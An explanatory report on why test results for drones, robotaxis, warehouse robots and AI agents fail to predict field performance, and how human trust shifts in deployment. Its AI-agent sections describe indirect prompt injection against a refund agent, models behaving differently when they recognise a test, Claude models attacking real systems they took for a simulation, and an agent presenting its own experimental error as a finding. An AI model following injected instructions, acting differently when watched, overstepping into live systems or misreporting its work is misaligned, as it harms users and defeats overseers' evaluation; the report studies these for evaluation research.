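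A DW reporter watched a crew near Pokrovsk use an HX-2 on a day it had chosen for the weather (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The motor failed to start at first. After takeoff, clouds moved in despite the forecast, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted the flight. On its next deployment the crew hit a truck, which it credited to better weather. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and did not answer a question about the current hit rate.

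Helsing has a point, and there is too little evidence to judge the drone as it now stands. The evidence is more useful for judging the trials. A hit rate near 100% in Germany, the UK and Kenya gave Ukrainian crews little idea of how the drone would perform when they launched it from a strip of forest, under cloud, against an enemy with jammers. Poor early results can also improve. The unit's senior sergeant told DW that Helsing's older drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first. After the company acted on feedback, the HF-1 hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk.

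Reuters reported in November 2025 that some equipment made by the American company Anduril had also fallen short of the company's claims of battlefield readiness. Its Ghost drone had suffered setbacks in Ukraine, and two of its Altius drones had failed in US Air Force tests that month. Anduril's founder had said in March that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That total can't show how reliable the drones are, because it leaves out failed flights.

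#### The V-BAT

The V-BAT, a surveillance drone from the American company Shield AI, is the best candidate for a drone whose field results matched its tests. It succeeded only after an early failure, which *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025) describes. The first V-BATs that the company sent to Ukraine could not cope with jamming, so Shield AI spent about eight months adding Hivemind, its software for navigating and carrying out missions without remote control.

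In the summer of 2024, the new version went through two tests. In the first, testers spent two days trying to bring it down with seven jammers. In the second, it flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and found a Russian surface-to-air missile system, which Ukrainian forces then hit with a rocket. Ukrainian documents reviewed by Fortune record both tests as successful. The company says V-BATs flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and identified over 200 targets.

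These results suggest that a test with real jammers can be a good guide to whether a drone will work under jamming. They do not give a field success rate, because the company's figures exclude failed missions. A jamming test also goes out of date as the opponent changes its methods. GovAI recommends that the US military develop evaluations under harsh real-world conditions, and these would need to be repeated regularly for the same reason.

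The V-BAT's wider safety record is disputed. *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a Reuters investigation by Jeans from June 2026, reports that crashes during testing or training destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on those crashes but said that its customers had had only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025. Nobody can compare the two rates without the flight hours for each group, though the drone's apparently better record with customers would make sense if testers were pushing it to its limits. A former product manager also alleges that the company falsified data in its mishap reports, but Shield AI says that his claims lack merit.

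### People and machines that react

Most people who affect a system's performance are going about their business, not opposing the system, and they adjust to what the machine does. The UK Highway Code tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To obey, an automated car has to predict what the other driver will do. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that if the designers' assumptions about other road users are wrong, the safety of the whole system comes into question.

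They also describe an automated car in a busy market square, where people wander across the road. The safest policy is to wait until the way is clear, but the car may then hardly move. Creeping forward could work better, because it prompts people to make room. Over time, pedestrians who learn that the car always stops may step out more readily, and a two-week trial could end before they form the habit.

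#### The San Francisco power cut

Machines can also interfere with one another. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes some Waymo cars stopping at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopping in the middle of the intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them.

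Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they may also send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually paused the service.

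Cars that pass every test alone can fail as a fleet. Suppose 500 cars share 20 remote operators, who each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request about once every 50 minutes. The operators then receive about 10 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to queue.

In a power cut, each car sends the operators a request after every five minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 40 requests a minute, so each of the 500 cars gets an answer once every 500 ÷ 40 = 12.5 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 7.5, often at an intersection. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem, because that car would get its answer in half a minute.

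The delays in the field also had a physical cause. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

City officials questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority, gives these figures for the day:

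- Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes.
- People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases.
- At least three cars hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

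The figure of 1,500 may count some cars more than once, since Fortune reports that Waymo's San Francisco fleet is in the hundreds. It is still useful because the 7,000 crossings need to be compared with a count of failures. If every stall was a failed attempt to cross a dark intersection, and none of the 7,000 crossings began with a stall, the cars succeeded about 82% of the time (7,000 out of 8,500). Both assumptions are doubtful, so this is only a rough estimate.

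At the hearing, Waymo apologised and admitted that it "did not perform well". It has since changed several things:

- The cars now receive information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.
- Hotline dispatchers get more training, and staff sort operational problems by priority.
- The company keeps a line of communication open for large-scale events.

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has per car or when it would have more capacity, so outsiders cannot check whether the backlog could recur. The software change also reduces human checks by making cars request confirmation less often, and some of those checks may have prevented mistakes.

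Waymo's driving software could often handle a dark traffic light, but the remote staff and the hotline were overwhelmed. Those people are part of the system, and a test of the car alone leaves them out. Waymo says that its confirmation routine had worked in smaller power cuts. These had in effect served as tests, but with too few dark lights to overload the staff. The routine dated from early deployment, when there were fewer cars, and Waymo began adapting it to the size of the fleet only after the December failure.

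Preparing for one emergency may not help with the next. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

### Requirements that left something out

Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate incomplete requirements with a warehouse robot whose specification says that it must never hit a wall. An engineer gives the specification to a synthesiser, a program that tries to construct a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Nobody has stated that walls stay where they are, so the worst case is a wall that moves and hits the robot. No controller can prevent that, so the synthesiser reports that no valid controller exists. A solution becomes possible once the engineer adds the assumption that walls cannot move.

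The engineer has replaced the requirement G, "the robot never hits a wall", with A → G, where A is the assumption "walls never move". If A is false, A → G is true whatever the robot does. A robot that crashes into a sliding partition as it closes has therefore met its specification, and verification would not reveal the problem. Neither would tests in a hall with fixed walls, because A is true there.

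The specification also doesn't require the robot to do any work. A robot that never moves will never hit a fixed wall, so the synthesiser could return a controller that leaves it parked. The engineer has to add that the robot must deliver goods, and perhaps how quickly.

A human warehouse worker knows without being told that walls don't move. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that people use common sense to fill such gaps in their instructions, but the designers of an autonomous system have to find them all. The synthesiser at least fails when an assumption is missing, which makes the omission obvious. A robot that learned to navigate from examples in a building with fixed walls would probably give no such warning. Filling the gaps can also be laborious. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite an infusion pump whose engineers had to write a "much more complex" specification to get rid of one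 false result.

The power cut exposed a similar omission. The requirement to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop covers one car at one intersection, and asking for confirmation only works if someone answers soon. A more complete requirement might be that staff must answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds even when every traffic light in the service area is dark. Testers could check much of that in a simulation.

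Some requirements are harder to specify. Rule 163 of the Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. Learner drivers learn what counts as cutting in from many particular cases, and driving tests check that they interpret the rule in roughly the same way. For an autonomous car, engineers have to turn the rule into something a machine can check, such as a minimum distance at each speed. Any such number will be wrong in some traffic, so a car can obey it and still annoy or endanger the driver behind.

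When engineers can write an assumption down, the operator knows what to watch for in the field. If the warehouse manager installs a sliding partition, the assumption that walls never move is no longer true, and staff can keep the robot out of that aisle until someone revises its specification and retests it.

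## AI agents that differ between evaluation and deployment

The warehouse engineer could write down the assumption that walls never move, and staff could then watch for any that did. Tests of AI agents also rest on assumptions, but an agent can make some of them false through its normal work. It may carry a mistaken note in its memory from one week to the next, or start using a tool that its testers never saw. The company is then running a system that differs from the one it tested, even if nobody has changed the software.

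*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight assumptions, in four groups, that testing practices make about the system under test. It argues that the features that make agents useful weaken all eight. Richard, Frase and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO military bodies, and asked what each practice assumes. The paper is about how commanders direct forces, but the assumptions apply just as well to a hypothetical agent that handles complaints and refunds for an online shop.

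### Eight assumptions behind the tests

#### Specifiability

Testers can't try every case, so they sort cases into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test a few from each. This relies on the first assumption, that the system's behaviour is bounded and falls into such classes. Suppose an AI agent handles complaints from two customers about late parcels. It refunds the first customer. It refunds the second too, but also uses its access to the order system to cancel three other orders that it expects to arrive late. Both customers get their money and a polite email, so both runs would pass a test that checks only the refund and the email.

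Richard and colleagues conclude that testers must judge an agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of decisions and tool calls that led to the result. In their military example, an agent proposes two unit reassignments that a tester might put in the same class. One moves a maintenance unit, but the other leaves the main force unscreened an hour before it goes into action.

The second assumption is that testers can specify the inputs in advance. An agent that opens emails and searches the web selects part of its own input while it runs. A customer could hide a sentence in an email telling the agent to pay the maximum refund, and the language model might follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Checking the format of incoming emails does not stop it, because a malicious email can be correctly formatted.

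An agent's choice of sources can also confound comparisons. If it consults different sources on busy days than on quiet days, a tester who compares the two cannot tell whether the workload or the sources caused a difference in its behavior.

The third assumption is that the agent stays connected to the same tools and systems. Three weeks after the test, the shop might connect its agent to the loyalty scheme, and the agent could begin giving away points as compensation. The test did not check whether the agent would do that sensibly.

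#### Stability

The fourth assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. This can fail when the agent has memory. If it writes down a wrong refund rule in its fifth run, every later run may repeat the error. If every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ, n runs give as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 runs give about as much information as nine independent ones. A success rate of 90% would then have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, while a tester who assumed independence would calculate 3.

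The tester could wipe the agent's memory before each run. That makes the runs closer to independent, but customers will deal with an agent whose memory is full.

The fifth assumption is that test evidence stays current until someone declares a change to the system. During a postal strike, the refund agent might learn to pay every claim against one carrier without checking. It may keep doing so after the strike ends, yet its version number is unchanged and no rule requires a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the evidence current, but Richard and colleagues point out that it would also remove an ability that users want.

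The sixth assumption is that the objective stays the same. Suppose the shop tells its agent to treat customers fairly and control costs, and in the Christmas rush the agent starts approving small claims without reading them. It may have adapted sensibly, because checking a £3 claim costs more than paying it, or it may have drifted into keeping the queue short for its own sake. The payments look the same either way, and Richard and colleagues found no standard criterion for telling adaptation from drift.

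#### Composability

The seventh assumption is that testers can predict how a system will behave from tests of its parts. Many agents delegate work to sub-agents, which pass their results on in ordinary language. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system with separate sub-agents for supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each can produce a plan that is sound on its own, but the plans can assume different positions and timetables for the same troops. The contradiction appears only when the main agent combines the plans, so testing the sub-agents one at a time would miss it.

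Testing the whole assembly does not automatically solve the problem either, because its results vary so much between runs. Richard and colleagues cite research on ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

#### Supervisability

The last assumption is that a human operator can keep the system under control. To do that, the operator needs an accurate picture of what the system is doing, the authority to intervene and enough time. Delegation to sub-agents leaves the operator less time to check each action. If the shop's sub-agents propose 60 refunds an hour and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each one, the supervisor can check only 30 an hour, and the other 30 either wait or go through unchecked.

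The approval rate rises both when the agent improves and when operators stop reading its proposals, so the rate alone does not show which has happened. Richard and colleagues recommend recording which proposals operators reject, and why. They do not assess methods for testing supervision, partly because operators can calibrate their reliance on an agent only if they know how well it performs, which they can't know if the agent is unstable.

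### The step from evidence to claim

An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. The shop might claim that the agent will handle at least 95% of complaints correctly next quarter, and its evidence might be that the agent handled 970 out of 1,000 test complaints correctly. The argument would be that the agent, its tools and the complaints it receives next quarter will resemble those in the test.

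According to Richard and colleagues, the weakness in this argument is that the test result may be a poor guide to performance in the field, even if the claim is clear, the evidence is honest, and the shop has followed every testing rule. Running another 10,000 complaints through the same test would narrow the margin of error around 97%, but it would not show that next quarter will be similar.

Richard and colleagues think narrower claims can still be supported if the methods behind them mature. A shop could claim only that its agent handles late-parcel complaints, with a fixed list of tools and a measured amount of variation between runs. It could also use software to block any refund above £100 unless a person approves it. The argument for that limit depends much less on predicting the agent's behaviour, because the software checks each payment before it goes out. They add that some evidence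 can come only from use and should carry an expiry date.

Judging an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps, is harder than enforcing a limit. These records are long and people are slow to read them, so testers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They consider these judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

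For their review, Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents and testing methods work, and ran no experiments to measure them. They also relied on public documents, so military testers may already have dealt with some of the problems in classified programmes or undocumented practice. The eight assumptions are best used as a checklist. Studies that compare one setting with another are needed to measure how far results shift in practice.

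### Benchmarks and real work

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on this index in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results by hand. Despite their similar index scores, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

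Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round with older models, where the design is easiest to see. Epoch set 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

A score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfies. The leaders in that round also averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure because somebody has to find and fix every fault before Epoch can use the work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models'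 abilities.

An agent can satisfy most of a task's requirements on average and still rarely satisfy all of them. If a task had ten items and an agent satisfied each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others, it would satisfy all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). At 65%, it would do so about 1% of the time. Real items are neither independent nor equally hard, so actual pass rates may differ from these figures.

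The 17 points deserve some caution. If there were 11 tasks, as in the earlier round, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error would also be about 17 points. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task before the October results because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch drops tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always make models look somewhat worse than employees.

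Results on freelance work are similar, with a clearer trend. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the index's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5, which is older than the models in Epoch's November round, reached 15.8%. The gap between performance on benchmarks and on paid work is therefore real, but any figure for it goes out of date within months.

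### The model alone and the model with a user

Epoch's models worked without help, but many systems are deployed to assist a person. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested the effect of this difference in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study from 2025. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them which conditions might be the cause and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

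When researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

That is a gap of more than 60 points in naming conditions. The models had the same medical knowledge throughout, but much of it was lost in the conversation. Users often left out important symptoms, and when a model offered several possibilities, they did not reliably pick the right one. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, and these did better than the real people. A developer who tests with simulated users instead of real ones may therefore miss much of the problem.

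All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also weren't ill, so they couldn't report symptoms that the description left out, and they had less reason to persist. The size of the gap today is therefore uncertain, but it still isn't safe to test a medical model alone and assume that patients will get the same results.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a surprising result about how expert users judged AI tools. In this randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI tools.

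Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A tester who had only asked them would have reported a large benefit.

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new recruits. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include zero. METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the current effect.

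The main problem was that developers had grown used to AI, and some refused to join a study that would require them to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective.

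A study underestimates the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40, and all 100 would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 23%. If developers hold back 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving in the study is about 16%.

Some developers also could not say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. In this case the test probably made the tool look worse than it was in ordinary use, so correcting every trial result downwards would have been a mistake.

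### Agents that recognise a test

Like people in an experiment, a language model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Signs of a test can include obviously invented names, a folder of confidential files that is suspiciously easy to find, or a task that resembles a published benchmark. If the model acts differently because of these signs, the test doesn't measure how it behaves in deployment.

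Leading developers discuss test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, in their system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Developers also look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity, and some have suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour changes. When a model remarks that something looks like a test, its good behaviour in that run is weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment, though the remark doesn't prove that it would have acted differently otherwise.

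The size of the effect depends on how often the agent recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Let p be the share of test runs that it takes for tests, a the rate at which it breaks a rule in those runs, and b the rate when it takes the situation for real. The tester will observe

observed rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

In a hypothetical example, an agent breaks a rule 1% of the time when it classifies a task as a test and 6% of the time when it does not. If it correctly classifies 80% of the tests, the rate observed in testing is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. In the field, where it classifies almost no tasks as tests, the rate is close to 6%, about three times as high.

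Suppose the tester now makes the scenarios more realistic, so that the agent recognises only 40% of them, and the observed rate rises to 4%. Extending a straight line through the two results to the point where the agent recognises no tests gives the field rate, 6%.

The calculation works only if the added realism changes nothing except p and the tester can measure p. Both conditions are hard to meet, because realistic scenarios are often harder or more tempting in other ways, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. A tester who counts only the runs in which the agent writes down its suspicion will underestimate p. Even so, a rule-breaking rate that rises as tests get more realistic is a good reason to distrust the original result.

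An agent may also be more reckless in a test than it would be with real customers if it believes nothing is at stake. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent will behave worse in the field, or add a standard safety margin to cover the difference.

### Agents that mistake the real world for a test

An agent that mistakes live systems for a simulation can do real damage. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

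Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judges the models' behaviour to be misaligned. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The testers were at fault for giving the models false information and failing to isolate them, but that does not excuse the models. Suppose that stopping to ask does 1 unit of harm if the target is simulated, and that attacking does 1,000 units if it is real. Stopping is then better whenever the probability that the target is real exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. An instruction from the testers is good evidence that the targets are simulated, but it can hardly push the probability of a real target below that threshold once there are visible signs that the target is real.

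Anthropic was assessing its own models, and a failure rate cannot be calculated from four incidents without a count of comparable tests. The incidents still show that a written instruction cannot replace a network barrier. Richard and colleagues treat the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July as symptoms of a wider problem, which is that testing of the most capable models remains largely improvised.

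Developers could reduce both kinds of error by training agents to act as though every situation might be real. Then a and b in the formula above would be equal, and the number of tests the agent recognised would no longer matter. But a cybersecurity test has to measure how well a model can attack, and a model that treats every target as a real company should refuse. Testers could give the model truthful permission to attack specific machines that they own, and block its access to all others.

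## Why people trust a system differently in the field

Volunteers in a trial usually know they are in one. They are rested, an engineer is nearby, and nobody gets hurt if the robot takes a wrong turn. After deployment, the same people may be in danger, answer for the outcome and work long shifts. The novelty wears off, and training, orders and colleagues' stories shape what they expect. Any of these can change their trust even if the system performs as it did in the trial.

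Some of these influences raise trust and others lower it. Some change how much people rely on a system without changing how much they trust it. Researchers have rarely measured the same people's trust in both testing and the field. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, user surveys and experiments that imitate field conditions.

### Ten interviews in UK defence

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard held ten hour-long online interviews over a year, in partnership with a defence organisation that they do not name. The participants included two Army majors, a man with 23 years in the Air Force, several engineers and analysts, and a head of innovation in counter-terrorism policing. From their answers, the researchers drew three levels of trust:

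- Absolute trust is complete and unquestioned, and the user hands over control. People in less senior positions tended towards it, mostly in land forces, where training teaches them to act on orders.
- Interactional trust is conditional and rises or falls with each encounter. People in technical, security and intelligence jobs tended towards it.
- Self-based trust depends on the user's own skill and ability to take over. Pilots and others who make their own decisions tended towards it.

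If this is right, the engineer, the pilot and the soldier could give a system the same trust score in a trial but react differently when it starts to fail in the field. The engineer's trust should fall as the system's performance drops. The pilot may stay unconcerned as long as the override works, and the soldier may keep relying on the system until the orders change.

The evidence for who belongs at which level is limited. The list of participants includes no private soldier, so the claim about junior land forces must rest on very few people. Participants also moved between levels. The clearest statement of trust on orders, "I trust something because I'm told to", came from the Air Force man, although the study attributes self-based trust mainly to the Air Force. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard call their typology illustrative and caution that the high stakes of defence may affect trust in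 ways that do not apply elsewhere.

Similar caution applies to their warning that good trust metrics in a controlled setting may not carry over to the real one. They draw it from the interviews and from Lee and See's earlier work, and did not measure anyone's trust in both settings. The warning is plausible, but ten interviews cannot show how large the trust gap is, or even whether trust usually falls.

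### Real danger

Danger seems to make people rely on a system more, at least when they have little time to think. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot they had reason to doubt.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Once the volunteer was inside the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The marked exit the volunteer had used to come in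 was in another direction.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform poorly. The researchers had expected the opposite. That half was only 13 people, but the 95% confidence interval for the proportion who would follow the robot still has a lower end of about 75%. In further trials with other volunteers, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Some people then questioned its directions, but others still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

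The experiment measured reliance, which does not prove trust. The volunteers also had a sensible reason to take the back exit, because smoke filled the hallway they had come in through. They knew they were in a study, though not its purpose, so some may have assumed that the university would not let them be harmed.

Georgia Tech contrasts the result of the staged fire with earlier simulations that had no realistic emergency, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that the feeling of danger may make overtrust more likely. That fits the results, but danger was not the only difference between the staged fire and the earlier simulations.

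#### Later experiments

Alan Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, later tested the same kind of decision in a virtual building. In some versions, one robot led the participant all the way to an exit. In others, each robot in a series pointed the participant to the next. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) gives the share of people who followed.

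| What participants had seen | One robot leads all the way | Robots point the way in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Robot made a mistake earlier | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd ran the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led, the share of people who followed it fell by 15 percentage points if they had seen it make a mistake and by 30 if they had seen a crowd. If the two effects added up, 30% would still have followed after seeing both. The actual figure was below 12%, so a crowd seems to matter more to people who already have a reason to doubt the robot.

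A physical experiment gave very different figures. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm while unsuspecting participants were busy with another task. A robot then offered to lead them to a more distant and less familiar exit. Across all conditions, 95% of the 112 participants followed it.

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes one of those conditions in detail. Fourteen people each followed a robot to a room, sat down to read, and heard the alarm four minutes later. Twelve of them then followed the robot out. About five people refused in the whole experiment, so only about three refused in all the other conditions combined. One of those conditions used several robots. If it resembled the virtual multi-robot approach, in which at most 27% of people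 followed, the virtual experiment greatly underestimated how many people would go where the robots sent them.

The 2023 experiment confirms that people will follow a robot when an alarm goes off. It is weaker evidence about faulty robots because in the condition with a detailed description, the robot had made no mistakes before the alarm. Nobody seems to have repeated the most striking part of the 2016 result on a larger scale.

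Wagner describes his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulation results in physical experiments as "mixed". Simulation did work for the simpler question of how people interpret a robot's directions. It made little difference whether they saw a virtual robot, a video of a real one or the robot itself. A developer can probably test on a screen whether people understand a signal, but not whether they will act on it in what seems to be a fire.

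Even a staged fire does not fully reproduce a real one. Participants know they are in an experiment, ethics boards limit how much it may frighten them, and word of a fake emergency soon spreads on a campus.

### Driving simulators and real roads

Driving researchers face a milder version of the same problem, since a crash in a simulator hurts nobody. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) examined 30 drivers' first contact with Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 (conditionally automated) driving system, on a German motorway. None of the drivers was familiar with such systems. The study looked at acceptance, trust, usability and user experience, on the grounds that real-world experience can differ significantly from experience in a simulator.

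Ratings from the road alone cannot test that premise. A researcher would need to assign drivers at random to the road or the simulator, give both groups the same route and takeover requests, and ask them the same questions. The groups would also have to be fairly large. If trust ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, a study with 30 drivers in each group would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points on the difference between the group averages, so it could easily miss a gap of 0.4.

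Drivers could trust a real car less than a simulated one because they can get hurt, or more because they know that the car is on sale and feel it keep smoothly to its lane. Another difference is that a simulator has to imitate other drivers' behaviour.

### Responsibility for the outcome

People who will have to answer for a failure tend to trust a system less. The Southampton interviews suggest that senior officers, who take responsibility for the consequences, are less willing to tolerate early faults in autonomous systems than in ordinary software. One Army major would make contingency plans if a fellow commander repeatedly missed a rendezvous, but thought it easier to stop using an autonomous vehicle that proved unreliable. Another participant said that many aircrew want to fly the aircraft and release the weapons themselves, and see no point in a system that does it for them.

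In 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) entered routine service on US Air Force F-16s. Collisions with the ground had been the leading cause of F-16 losses. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over the controls and pulls it up, whether or not the pilot does anything. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analyses a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, taken shortly after the system entered service, to find which factors were associated with their acceptance of it.

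The survey is unusually valuable because these pilots were flying with the system in ordinary service. But they answered it only once, so the results can show which pilots accepted Auto-GCAS more readily than others, not whether pilots in general trusted it more or less than the test pilots had.

The test pilots said they trusted the system more because it rarely stepped in unnecessarily and its recovery manoeuvre resembled what a pilot would do. Training that demonstrated its reliability also helped. A system that steps in only when the pilot has almost run out of time leaves the pilot with nearly all of the flying and the responsibility, which may be why pilots who insist on control could accept it.

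Responsibility can also make people rely on a machine more if they feel they can share the blame with it. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why people rely on a robot in a severe situation. They did not test the idea, but some experiments show that people readily take a machine's advice on life-and-death decisions.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser in a realistic command exercise. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, the cadets chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a hypothetical war. They then read a recommendation from their adviser to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and chose again.

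Nearly half of each group moved towards the advice, 49% with the robot and 48% with the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved changed their answers again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answers. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between robot and human is about 26 percentage points, so the similar results do not prove that the two were equally persuasive. No group answered twice without advice, and some cadets may have changed their minds simply because someone asked again.

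*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated task in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians. Participants often reversed their decisions when an AI disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. As in the cadets' exercise, nobody would die or face an inquiry because of these decisions. People whose decisions had real consequences might resist the advice more or be more grateful for it.

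### Workload and fatigue

Tired and busy people rely on automation more, but do not necessarily trust it more. A human factors engineer in the Southampton study said that when you are tired and overloaded, it is "quite nice to go with it", and added that there are grey areas where the system may not be perfect. The aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues also followed more prompts when they were busy. An operator at the end of a night shift might therefore accept almost every suggestion and still give the system a low trust score.

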